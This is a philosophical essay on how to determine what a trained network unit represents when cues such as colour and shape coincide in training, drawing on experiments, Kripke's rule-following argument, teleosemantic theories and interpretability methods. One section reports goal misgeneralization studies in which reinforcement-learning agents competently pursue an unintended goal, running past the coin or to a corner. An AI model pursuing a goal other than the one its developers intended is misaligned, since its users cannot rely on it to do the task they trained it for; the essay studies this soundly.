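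Newer experiments show that the differences between training runs can be all-or-nothing. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits. On that training data, a general method of addition gives the same answers as one that works only up to 35 digits. On 40-digit numbers, the runs at many model sizes fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. Averaging the runs would hide this, since few of them performed close to the average.

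A training run doesn't always settle on one rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studies language models whose training data allow either a rule based on word order or one based on grammatical structure. Accuracy on ordinary test data was stable in every run. On data that separated the rules, some runs settled on one rule, while others kept switching between the two during training. In the runs that kept switching, the rule the model follows depends on when training stops.

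The order of the examples makes no difference in the two-weight unit, because both examples give the same gradient, but it can matter in larger networks. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model six times from identical starting weights. The rate of wrongly transcribed words varied by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings like those in training, but by 8.57 points on a different collection. The run that did best on the first set did worst on the second. Most of the variation in the fairness measures they tested remained when they switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. This suggests that data order was a major cause, although they did not rule out small numerical differences between runs. Training on a larger and more varied set of recordings reduced the variation.

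Larger models may also vary less between random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of language models trained with different seeds. During training, the models first became more alike, then diverged, and then slowly became more alike again. The last stage was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones. But these comparisons average over many words, and predictions converged less reliably for rare words than for common ones, so two models could agree closely on average and still differ on unusual inputs.

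### From sensitivity to content

When two cues coincide throughout the training data, inductive bias can determine which one a network learns. The unit that started from zero is more sensitive to the second cue than to the first, even before it receives a crossed input, in which the cues disagree. On Neander's theory, this difference in sensitivity matters for what the unit represents.

But sensitivity doesn't determine which responses are errors. The output of −0.8 on the crossed input (1, −3) is correct if the unit represents the sign of the second cue and a mistake if it represents the sign of the first. If the labels came from a rule about the first cue, the output would be a mistake under Millikan's theory, even though the second cue has nine times as much influence on it.

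Sensitivity also comes in degrees. If the second cue is k times as large as the first, gradient descent from zero gives it a share of k²/(1 + k²) of the output, which is 0.5 for k = 1, 0.8 for k = 2 and 0.99 for k = 10. It isn't obvious how large this share must be before the unit represents only the second cue rather than both. We could choose a threshold, but the calculation doesn't justify any particular one.

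Most of the experiments measured the output of a whole network or what a decoder could read from a whole layer, so they don't show which cue any particular unit responds to. A network whose output follows colour can still contain units that respond to shape. When the cues disagreed more often in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, different neurons in the same network specialised in different cues.

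An inductive bias is also a tendency across many training runs, whereas a label describes one feature in one network. If nearly all networks of a given design follow colour, colour is a sensible first guess for a new one. But that guess would be wrong, for example, for a network first trained to classify by shape whose weights still reflected that training.

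## How the trained network would respond if the variables came apart

Once training stops, the weights determine the unit's activation a(x) for every image x that fits the network's input, including red circles and blue squares. A red circle will produce the same activation next year as it would today, so a distribution shift only reveals a response that the weights had already determined.

How the unit would respond to a shift in the data is settled before any shift happens, and this is the strongest reason to think that there is already a fact about its content. Similarly, a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because fragility is a disposition, a fact about what something would do under certain conditions. If content depends on dispositions, we can ask what the unit represents without asking what the engineers wanted or how training went. The unit would also have the same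 content in an identical network whose weights came from a random number generator. Etiological theories deny this because they hold that content depends on history.

The argument needs more care for some networks. If dropout stays on after training, the weights fix a probability for each possible activation value instead of a single value. In a language model, the activation at one word depends on all the text before it, so x has to be the whole text. A network that keeps learning after its release computes a new function after each update. But at any given moment, how the network would respond to a crossed input doesn't depend on whether it ever receives one.

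### Five patterns of response

The table gives invented activations for five units that are indistinguishable on the training images.

| Unit | Red square (seen) | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle (seen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shape only | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Colour AND shape | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Colour OR shape | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
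| Graded mixture | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The colour-only pattern suggests the label "red", and the shape-only pattern suggests "square". The AND pattern suggests "red and square", but a unit that is active only on images very similar to the red squares in training would produce the same row. If all the training squares were upright, testing the unit on a tilted red square could distinguish the two. The OR pattern suggests "red or square", though the disjunction problem applies to this label.

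No single label describes the mixture unit, whose activation is 0.7 for red plus 0.3 for square, because its effect depends on the threshold above which later layers react. If the threshold is 0.5, the unit affects them exactly as a colour unit would. At 0.8 it works like the AND unit, and at 0.2 like the OR unit.

One calculation shows whether colour and shape contribute separately:

a(red square) − a(red circle) − a(blue square) + a(blue circle)

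The result is 0 for the colour-only, shape-only and mixture units, because each activation is a sum of a colour part and a shape part. It is 1 for the AND unit and −1 for the OR unit, where the effect of colour depends on the shape.

### Agents that run past the coin

Reinforcement learning trains a network, called an agent, by rewarding it for the results of its actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In all 100,000 generated training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so reaching the coin, going right and going to the wall coincided. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles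 competently but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The team made the end wall permeable to separate going right from going to the wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with random coin positions. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50% of levels, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's rate alone is therefore not good evidence that it had a graded mixture of two goals. Its small advantage may come from avoiding enemies and obstacles. In one level, the coin was in view behind the trained agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

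A few crossed examples in training can change this behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to reach coins anywhere.

A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the example of the red squares and blue circles. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape.

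The CoinRun agent shows why these behavioural results don't identify what any one unit responds to. Its network has an actor output, which chooses the next move, and a critic output, which estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. With the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through, while the actor kept choosing to move right. The two outputs therefore followed different variables even though both used the same earlier layers. A unit in those layers could respond to the wall, to the agent's position, or to something else that helps to compute both outputs.

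Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside another agent from the same project. Its training mazes always had cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares, and in new mazes it sometimes went to the top right corner instead of the cheese. Yet 11 of the 128 channels (grids of units that cover the maze) that the team inspected about halfway through the network tracked the cheese wherever it was.

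They tested these channels in 200 mazes by replacing their activations with activations from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So an agent that passes the cheese by can still contain units that track it. In training, however, the cheese wasn't always exactly in the corner. It moved around within the 5 × 5 region, so tracking it was useful.

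### Robots that follow the camera angle

In a more recent experiment, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026, *When Listening Becomes Easier*) trained several policies to control robots from camera images and a written instruction, using two simulated tasks with bowls in different places. Each task always came with its own camera viewpoint, so a policy could identify the task from either the instruction or the viewpoint. The team then tested the policies on crossed episodes, which paired each instruction with the other task's viewpoint. They counted a policy as following the viewpoint if its gripper was nearer the wrong bowl when it first closed.

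The table gives averages over three random seeds for the largest difference in viewpoint.

| Policy | Success on training pairings | Success on crossed pairings | Follows viewpoint on crossed pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1 have the same design except for the pretrained model that processes images and text. They were trained on the same demonstrations but responded differently to crossed inputs, which fits the earlier evidence that something besides the data determines which cue a model follows. But SmolVLA did not reliably follow the instruction either, completing the instructed task in only 10% of crossed episodes.

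The result also depended on which cues coincided. On a physical robot, the team trained SmolVLA to move a cup left or right, with the cup's colour matching the instruction. In crossed trials, the policy never followed the colour and succeeded 77.5% of the time. When a blue towel in the background also matched the instruction, the policy followed the visual cues in 27.5% of crossed trials. These figures come from one trained policy per condition.

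Gerigk and colleagues could predict the behaviour without letting a robot move. They averaged the final-layer activations that a policy uses to choose its actions, which gives a vector h(x) for each crossed input x. They then compared h(x) with the average vector c_task for the training pairing with the same instruction and the average vector c_cue for the training pairing with the same viewpoint:

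m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

A positive m means the activations are closer to those for the matching viewpoint. Across 21 combinations of policy and viewpoint difference, m closely tracked how often the policy followed the viewpoint (rank correlation 0.83). Crossed images were enough to find the response, which supports the claim that it is settled before deployment.

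But the measure describes a whole set of activations, and individual layers can follow a different variable from the final action. In the three policies analysed layer by layer, visual information moved the early activations towards the viewpoint. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to reverse much of this effect. An early unit in SmolVLA could therefore respond to the viewpoint even though the robot's actions don't follow it.

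An extra training objective that made the visual cue less useful cut π0's rate of following the viewpoint from 99% to 0%. After this kind of training, probes could still identify the task from the visual activations. A network can therefore retain information about a cue that its behaviour no longer follows.

### Plus and quus

Suppose a researcher measures the classifier's unit directly and finds the colour-only pattern. Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* contains an argument against inferring from this that the unit represented red all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument as follows.

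Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different operation, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

All your past answers fit both plus and quus. If you meant quus, then 5 is the answer that agrees with what you meant in the past. The sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

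Kripke's sceptic grants, for the sake of argument, that you know every fact about your mind and behaviour, and still claims that none of these facts makes it true that you meant plus. A researcher who knew all of a network's weights, and its activation on every possible image, would be in a similar position.

An obvious answer, that you meant plus because you were disposed to say 125, has trouble accounting for mistakes, since people are disposed to make those too. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But if meaning simply follows dispositions, Smith means some other operation, for which 28 is the right answer.

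The same problem applies to the colour-only unit, which could be a square detector that misclassifies red circles as squares. Measuring its response to more red circles won't show which description is correct, because both predict the same activations.

Kripke also objects that human dispositions cover only finitely many cases. Nobody has a disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so a version of quus that differs from plus only for such numbers fits everything a person would ever do. This objection is weaker when applied to an image classifier, because there are finitely many images of a given size and colour depth, and the weights determine an activation for each of them.

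### Choosing the dispositions that count

The philosopher Jared Warren replied in 2020 that only some dispositions determine meaning. As *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo, 2021) summarises his view, "plus" means addition if, in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, a person would give the sum and would keep giving it after rechecking. A situation is normal if nothing outside or inside the person is interfering with their thinking, so answers that someone gives while drunk or exhausted don't count.

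On a similar account of the classifier, the unit represents red if it is active on almost all red things, and on almost nothing else, whenever the camera and the hardware are working. This allows for occasional errors, such as a failure on one red circle with an unusual pattern of noise. But any consistent response counts as correct on this account, so a unit that is active on all red circles can't be a square detector with a systematic fault. Someone who thinks such detectors are possible, as Millikan's theory implies, will reject the account.

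The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Warren's description of normal situations has to rule out the possibility that the person means something like quus and is answering wrongly. It is hard to see how it could do this without saying that the person means addition, which Warren can't include because he wants to explain meaning in terms that don't already involve it.

Guardo instead points out that a person may be disposed to answer 125 when sober and something else when drunk, and that both dispositions are real. Even if the sober answers match what we ordinarily take "plus" to mean, Warren must still explain why those answers determine the meaning. Guardo rejects the replies that they are the right answers, that they are given under ideal conditions, and that they are given under standard conditions.

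What the classifier's unit represents depends on which dispositions count. The unit responds to high red values, so it also responds to a white circle under a red lamp. If only daylight images count, the unit represents something like red surfaces, and its response to the white circle is an error. If lamplight counts too, the unit represents high red values, and the same response is correct. The weights determine the activation in both cases, but not which kind of light is normal.

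### Testing whether a model has learned a rule

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (October 2026), Barman, Naim and Asher apply Kripke's argument to language models. They argue that success on a finite set of tests doesn't show that a model has learned a rule, even if the tests go beyond its training data. In reply to an appeal to dispositions, they ask how anyone knows that a model has a plus disposition and not a quus disposition. This is a question about evidence, but a model can have a definite disposition even if no finite number of tests would identify it.

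They also distinguish failing to follow a rule from following it imperfectly. A model that has learned addition might still get worse on longer sums because of limited memory or precision, but they expect a gradual decline. In one experiment, they gave models an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit, the same for all lengths, and asked them to write out every step. As the numbers grew from 5 digits to 35, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% to 39%, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's fell from 82% to 0%. Neither model is close to the current state of the art, but the results show how hard such declines are to interpret.

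If a model follows the rule with a small, constant chance of error at each digit, 90% accuracy on 5 digits implies 0.9⁷, or about 48%, on 35 digits. Qwen3-32B scored 39%, not far below this, so its decline could largely come from accumulated small errors. For Llama, the same calculation gives about 25%, well above the 0% it scored. But Qwen3-32B's written steps are evidence against explaining its decline this way. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of steps, so even its right answers are weak evidence that it was applying the rule.

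A few examples can establish much more about a function if we know how it treats a whole class of inputs. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani et al., 2025) studies functions that rearrange lists. Suppose the result is the same whether we remove items before or after applying the function, and likewise for replacing items. The single example [2, 3] → [3, 2] then determines the output for [2, 4, 3]. Removing the 4 from that output must leave [3, 2], removing the 3 must leave [4, 2], and removing the 2 must leave [3, 4], so the output must be [3, 4, 2].

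Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could question the symmetries. A network's design can sometimes guarantee a symmetry, such as treating a shape the same way wherever it appears in an image. But this doesn't help with the classifier, because no such symmetry connects red squares with red circles.

### Which crossed inputs are fair tests

If responses to crossed inputs are evidence about content, a debate about Kripke's objection that human dispositions are finite suggests one limit on which inputs can provide it. Simon Blackburn pointed out that a glass is disposed to break even in places it will never reach, such as Alpha Centauri. Paul Boghossian replied that we can imagine the glass there without changing it, whereas a person who could add the largest numbers would need a brain the size of the universe. In this respect, a red circle is a fair test because the same network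 can process it, but an image too large for the network's input is not, because processing it would require a different network.

Some inputs are poor tests even though the network can process them. For example, if a researcher enters red values ten times higher than any camera can record, the unit will have some activation, but that activation may reveal little about how the unit treats colour and shape in ordinary images.

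Even an ordinary-looking crossed image can differ from the training images in more than one way. Suppose a unit adds up the red values in the image and ignores shape. A circle as wide as a training square covers only π/4 of the square's area, or about 79%. If the unit's activation is 1 on the red square, it would be about 0.79 on the red circle, and the unit would seem to respond to a mixture of colour and shape. Making the circle about 13% wider would give it the same area as the square and remove the difference.

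Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail after a shift. It may competently pursue the wrong goal, or it may stop acting sensibly at all. The CoinRun agent still avoided obstacles, so its route is good evidence about which variable it followed. SmolVLA's failures in the simulated crossed episodes are harder to interpret, because in most of them it did not successfully follow either cue. A single unit has no goal to pursue, but researchers could check whether the activations around it stay within their usual range.

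Defining a fair input as one that is common in training would exclude every crossed input. It is more promising to call a red circle fair because its colour and shape are both familiar and only the combination is new, but this depends on how we describe the image. If we call an image "matched" when it shows a red square or a blue circle, then every training image is matched and a red circle isn't, so the red circle has an unfamiliar property. We could instead define fair inputs by the conditions in which the unit can do what it is supposed to do, but then we need an account of its function.

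### Functions without a history

Some philosophers define functions by what an item would do instead of what earlier items did. On Bence Nanay's modal theory, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, which depends roughly on how much the organism and its relatives reproduce. A diseased heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping would contribute to fitness. Nanay argues similarly that a mental state that guides action represents a property, such as the location of a cup, if carrying information about that property would contribute to fitness. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, which is based on regulation, a state represents something if the system that produces the state tends to correct it whenever the two fail to match. Schroeder intends his theory to allow Swampman to have states that represent things.

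Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that Nanay's and Schroeder's theories face a dilemma because both depend on dispositions. An object can have a disposition without displaying it. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble because it would dissolve under standard conditions, which exclude the film. But a knight in armour is less vulnerable, so the armour helps determine the disposition. Nanay and Schroeder have to decide whether an animal's actual body and surroundings are more like the armour or the film.

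If the surroundings are like the armour, content disappears too easily. In a dark room, an animal's visual system can't correct its states to match the surroundings, so on Schroeder's theory those states would represent nothing. On Nanay's theory, an animal with broken bones could lose the states that guide its actions, because no information would help it to reproduce. If the surroundings are like the film, the theories need standard conditions that exclude darkness and injury. Hundertmark argues that the most plausible standard is a body and environment in which everything works as designed, and that for animals, "designed" refers to past selection. The theories would then depend on history after all.

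We can adapt Nanay's theory to the classifier by replacing fitness with a low loss. The unit then represents red if carrying information about red would lower the loss. While all the inputs are red squares and blue circles, the theory gives no reason to choose red over square, or square over red. Suppose someone uses the classifier on all four combinations of colour and shape and scores it by shape. Information about square would then lower the loss more, so the unit would represent square. If the scoring changed to colour, the unit would represent red, although neither the weights nor any activation had changed.

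Choosing fixed standard conditions would prevent these changes. But if those are the training conditions, what the feature represents depends on the network's history, and the variables again can't be distinguished, because training contained no inputs on which they differed. A network with randomly generated weights would have no training conditions to use as the standard. Schroeder's theory has a more basic problem, because a classifier with frozen weights has no process that corrects an activation when it fails to match what it represents.

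Hundertmark thinks the best solution is to base functions on what items of a type do, instead of on each item's dispositions. A faulty unit could then get its function from working units of the same type. For a trained network, this requires deciding which units belong to the same type. If the type consists of matching units in exact copies of the network, they all respond to a red circle in the same way, so comparing them can't show whether the response is an error. If it consists of units in separately trained networks of the same design, some may respond to colour and others to shape.

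## How the rest of the network uses the feature

A unit's activation affects the output only through the later layers that take it as input. For Millikan, what a signal represents depends on what its user needs. In a network, a researcher can study how the signal is used by tracing the unit's circuit (the parts of the network that work together on a task) and changing activations along it. If the unit's place in its circuit showed whether it represents red or square, the researcher could tell without testing it on a red circle.

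### Testing for information, use and misrepresentation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns Harding's three criteria for representation into experiments. Harding divides a network at the layer under study. The earlier layers turn an input s into a vector of activations h(s), the later layers turn h(s) into an output, and each output receives a score on a task. She then asks whether the activations represent a property Z, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb.

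The information criterion requires the activations to carry information about Z. To test this, a researcher trains a probe to predict Z from h(s). If the probe's average error on held-out inputs is below a chosen threshold, the activations meet the criterion.

The use criterion requires the network to use that information in its task. The researcher alters h(s) to make Z harder to decode and checks whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode Z, so the alteration has to make every plausible probe for Z less certain. It also has to leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged, because otherwise the output might get worse for another reason. Suppose a researcher removes the information that "man" is singular from BERT's activations for a sentence beginning "The man with the children", and BERT no longer gives "waves" a higher probability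 than "wave". If the change also disrupted information about which noun goes with the verb, the result is poor evidence that BERT was using the noun's number.

The misrepresentation criterion requires that the activations h(s) could in principle be wrong about Z. To test this, the researcher changes the activations so that the probes' predictions move towards the true value of Z, again leaving other properties alone. If the output improves, h(s) misrepresented Z. Harding imagines that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the reason, changing the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

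None of these tests separates red from square in the classifier if the researcher has only the training images, because the unit carries the same information about both. The researcher can't run the use test, because a probe for red and a probe for square are the same probe on these images, so no alteration can make one less certain while leaving the other's predictions unchanged. The misrepresentation test has the same problem, because correcting a mistaken activation to "not red" is the same change as correcting it to "not square".

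Harding suggests that when two properties are correlated in the training data and an experimenter can't alter the information about one while controlling for the other, it may be genuinely indeterminate which of them the activations represent. But the experimenter may fail because of the data used to train the probes. If that data included images of all four combinations of red or not red and square or not square, the probes for red and square could differ, and an experimenter might then be able to alter the information about one property without the other.

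### Why erasing a property can erase its companion

Iterative null space projection is a popular way to test whether a network uses Z. A researcher trains a linear probe for Z, removes the direction the probe uses from the activations, and repeats this with new probes until no linear probe can predict Z. If the network then does worse at its task, it seems to have been using Z. Harding objects that nothing in the procedure prevents it from removing information about other properties too.

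Even with crossed images, erasing one property can affect another. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, and a probe for red uses a while a probe for square uses a + b. Projecting out the red direction sets a to zero on every image, so the square probe receives only b and its predictions change too. If the network's accuracy falls, the loss of either property could be the cause. The projection would leave the square probe's predictions unchanged only if the two directions were at right angles. A layer with d activations can have at most d directions that are all at right angles to one another, and language models represent far more properties than that.

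If the probes are trained only on red squares and blue circles, the directions for red and square are identical, so erasing red also erases square completely. The fall in accuracy then equally supports the claim that the network uses colour and the claim that it uses shape.

Harding suggests a gentler method, which changes the activations in small steps and adds a penalty for disturbing the probes for other properties. This could help when the directions partly overlap, but when they are identical, any step that changes the prediction for red also incurs the penalty for square.

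### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts much of this framework but drops the misrepresentation criterion. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents z if it carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to z, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. These conditions are jointly sufficient, and Yetman takes no position on whether they are necessary.

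Harding includes misrepresentation because it should explain a system's failures, as correct representation explains its successes. Yetman replies that a driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well on them. So a representation's accuracy doesn't by itself explain whether the system succeeds or fails.

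This is a good objection to Harding's test, which detects an error only if correcting it improves the output. Correcting the side streets wouldn't help a driver who never leaves the highway. The objection is weaker against the criterion itself, which requires only that error be possible. The second map can be wrong about the side streets only because it represents them. So the example shows that misrepresentation doesn't always cause failure, but it still relies on misrepresentation being possible.

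Yetman's account is about whether language models have representations, and it deliberately leaves open what they represent. On the classifier's training images, its conditions seem to hold for both red and square. The word "robust" might distinguish the two, because Yetman uses it to cover situations the system never meets. If only colour affects the unit, the output stays the same when a red square becomes a red circle, but changes when it becomes a blue square. The unit then supports robust behaviour towards red things but not towards square ones. But this depends on how the network would respond to crossed inputs, so the later layers' use of the unit in training doesn't determine which one the unit represents.

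### Shea on what explains success

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives use a larger role in determining content. The account starts from a system's task functions, which are outcomes that the system produces robustly, in a range of circumstances, and that evolution, learning or their contribution to the system's survival has stabilised. Any internal state correlates with many conditions in the world. On this account, the state represents the one whose correlation with it directly helps to explain how the system performs its task functions.

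Shea's example is a toy robot that moves along a bench to a power source and stops there. One component, r, varies with the robot's position, and another, t, varies with the position of the power source. A third computes δ = t − r, which controls the robot's speed. Suppose that a lamp at one end makes the light fade steadily along the bench, so that r correlates with brightness as well as position. The correlation with brightness could help explain how the robot reaches the power source, but only if we add that brightness varies with position. The correlation with position helps explain it without that addition, so r represents position. When position and brightness match perfectly, r has the same mutual information with both, so mutual information can't show which one r represents.

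A component's place between input and output also affects what it represents. ALCOVE, for example, is a neural network that sorts objects into two categories. Its input units respond to visual features, each hidden unit responds to one particular object, and the output units give the category. A hidden unit's activation correlates with both its object and that object's category. Shea concludes that the hidden unit represents the object, because "identify the object, then look up its category" is a better explanation of how the network works than "find the category, then find the category again".

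Shea suggests gathering evidence about content by asking which correlation, if stronger, would most improve the system's performance. This test doesn't settle the content of ALCOVE's hidden units. Confusing two objects from the same category does no harm, so a closer correlation with either the category or the object would help.

Like Sober, Shea answers Fodor's objection about the frog by treating selection as causal. We can't generally swap one property for another in a causal explanation just because they apply to the same things. Frogs survived because what they caught was nutritious, not because it was small and dark.

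Shea accepts that some indeterminacy remains. The frog's state may represent a fly or a flying nutritious object, and the robot's t may represent a power source or a place worth reaching. Systems with more interacting parts should be less indeterminate, because what each part represents has to fit with what the others represent. In one of Shea's examples, an animal sees moving coloured dots and is rewarded for judging either their colour or their direction. One brain state might represent that most dots are red, or that red covers most of the display. Another might represent that the reward depends on the colour of most dots, or on the colour that covers the most area. We can interpret both states in terms of the number of dots or both in terms of area, but mixing the two explains the animal's choices poorly.

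### The later layers learned from the same images

The classifier's task is to match the labels. If someone assigned the labels by shape, the unit's correlation with square directly explains the classifier's success, while its correlation with red does so only if we add that the red images were square. Shea's theory then seems to favour square, as Millikan's does, even if the unit responds only to colour. Shea accepts the same kind of result for Pietroski's kimu, holding that their state represents the absence of snorf even though they can't detect snorf.

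Shea, however, counts only correlations that hold for a unified reason. If the red images were all square by an accident of sampling, the unit's correlation with square may not count. Either way, the choice between red and square again depends on the labeller's rule, which the later layers don't reveal.

To see why the later layers don't help, suppose one of them multiplies the unit's activation a by a weight v and adds the result to z, the score for label 1. For a loss ℓ and step size η, gradient descent changes v by

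Δv = −η · (∂ℓ/∂z) · a

The activation and the error signal ∂ℓ/∂z are the same on every training image whether we describe the unit as responding to red or to square. Training would therefore produce the same v and the same later weights under either description, so tracing the circuit further doesn't help us decide between red and square. We can describe the whole chain in terms of colour or in terms of shape, just as we can describe both of the animal's brain states in terms of number or both in terms of area.

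The network's use of the unit would be more informative if it used the unit for a second task too. Suppose the network also learns to name the colours of cars, from photographs in which cars of every shape come in every colour, and the unit contributes to the answer "red". The unit's correlation with red explains why it helps with both tasks, but its correlation with square doesn't explain why it helps with the cars. This comparison works, though, because the car photographs separate colour from shape.

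### A classifier built on a pretrained model

Language models learn many such jobs during pretraining, when they learn to predict words in a huge collection of text. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used this to correct a classifier whose own training data couldn't separate two variables. They trained it on short professional biographies of only male professors, labelled 0, and female nurses, labelled 1, so gender and profession coincided exactly. They wanted it to classify by profession, and tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

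They built one classifier on each of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, by training a linear layer on the model's activations. They then applied a method called SHIFT:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to break the model's activations into features, and estimate how much the classifier's performance on its training data would change if each feature were set to zero. This picked out 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.
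2. Label each feature by looking at the texts in a large general corpus that activate it most, and at the words it makes the model more likely to predict.
3. Set to zero every feature that seems irrelevant to profession, such as one that promotes female-associated words in biographies of women. The team removed 55 features from Pythia and 43 from Gemma.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear layer on the original male professors and female nurses.

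The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. "Gender" is how often the output matched the person's gender, so we would expect 50% from a classifier that ignored gender. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy for profession in any of the four groups. The last row for each model is for a classifier trained on balanced data with correct labels for profession.

| Model | Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
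|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| | SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| | SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| | Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| | SHIFT | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| | SHIFT and retraining | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| | Trained on balanced data | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

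Half of the test biographies are crossed inputs (male nurses and female professors). Judging by the figures, the original Pythia classifier got the profession right for only about 25% of them, and SHIFT with retraining raised this to about 91%. For Gemma, it rose from 36% to 93%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features made almost no difference.

Retraining used the same biographies that had produced the original bias. But with most of the gender features removed, the linear layer had little gender information to learn from, so it learned to use profession.

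Marks and colleagues corrected the classifier without any labelled crossed biographies (female professors or male nurses), but crossed examples in general text still played a part. General text mentions plenty of women who aren't nurses and nurses who aren't women, so a model can predict words better if it tracks gender and profession separately. The researchers also used general text to label the features, where they could see a feature respond to women in many different jobs. If they had looked only at the male professors and female nurses, a feature for women and a feature for nursing would have had the same top examples.

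The method therefore wouldn't help with a classifier trained from scratch on red squares and blue circles. It might work if the classifier were built on a model pretrained on ordinary photographs, which include red things of many shapes.

SHIFT relies on people to decide what each feature responds to and which features are irrelevant to the task. The balanced test gives good evidence that the feature labels were right on the whole, although it doesn't check each one separately. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different annotators may label features differently. The training labels fit gender as well as profession, so someone who wanted a gender classifier could have kept the gender features and removed the others. SHIFT also needs features that people can interpret. When the team tried it with individual neurons, they could interpret almost none and gave up.

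### Many explanations for one network

Even when no variables coincide, a network's structure may not determine a single interpretation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to let them check candidate explanations exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned XOR from all four combinations of its two inputs.

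They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could compute XOR by themselves, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron in a circuit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, 45,543 in total.

A single neuron can fit two logic gates because its activations are numbers, and an interpreter has to decide which of them count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.25 counts as on, and AND if only activations above 0.75 do. Later neurons might use the full range of values, in which case the way they use the neuron gives no reason to prefer either threshold.

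The team also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could be carrying out each step. They called a match perfect if intervening on the neurons always had the same effect on the output as intervening on the corresponding steps. This is a demanding causal test, but 159 matches passed it, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from large language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why.

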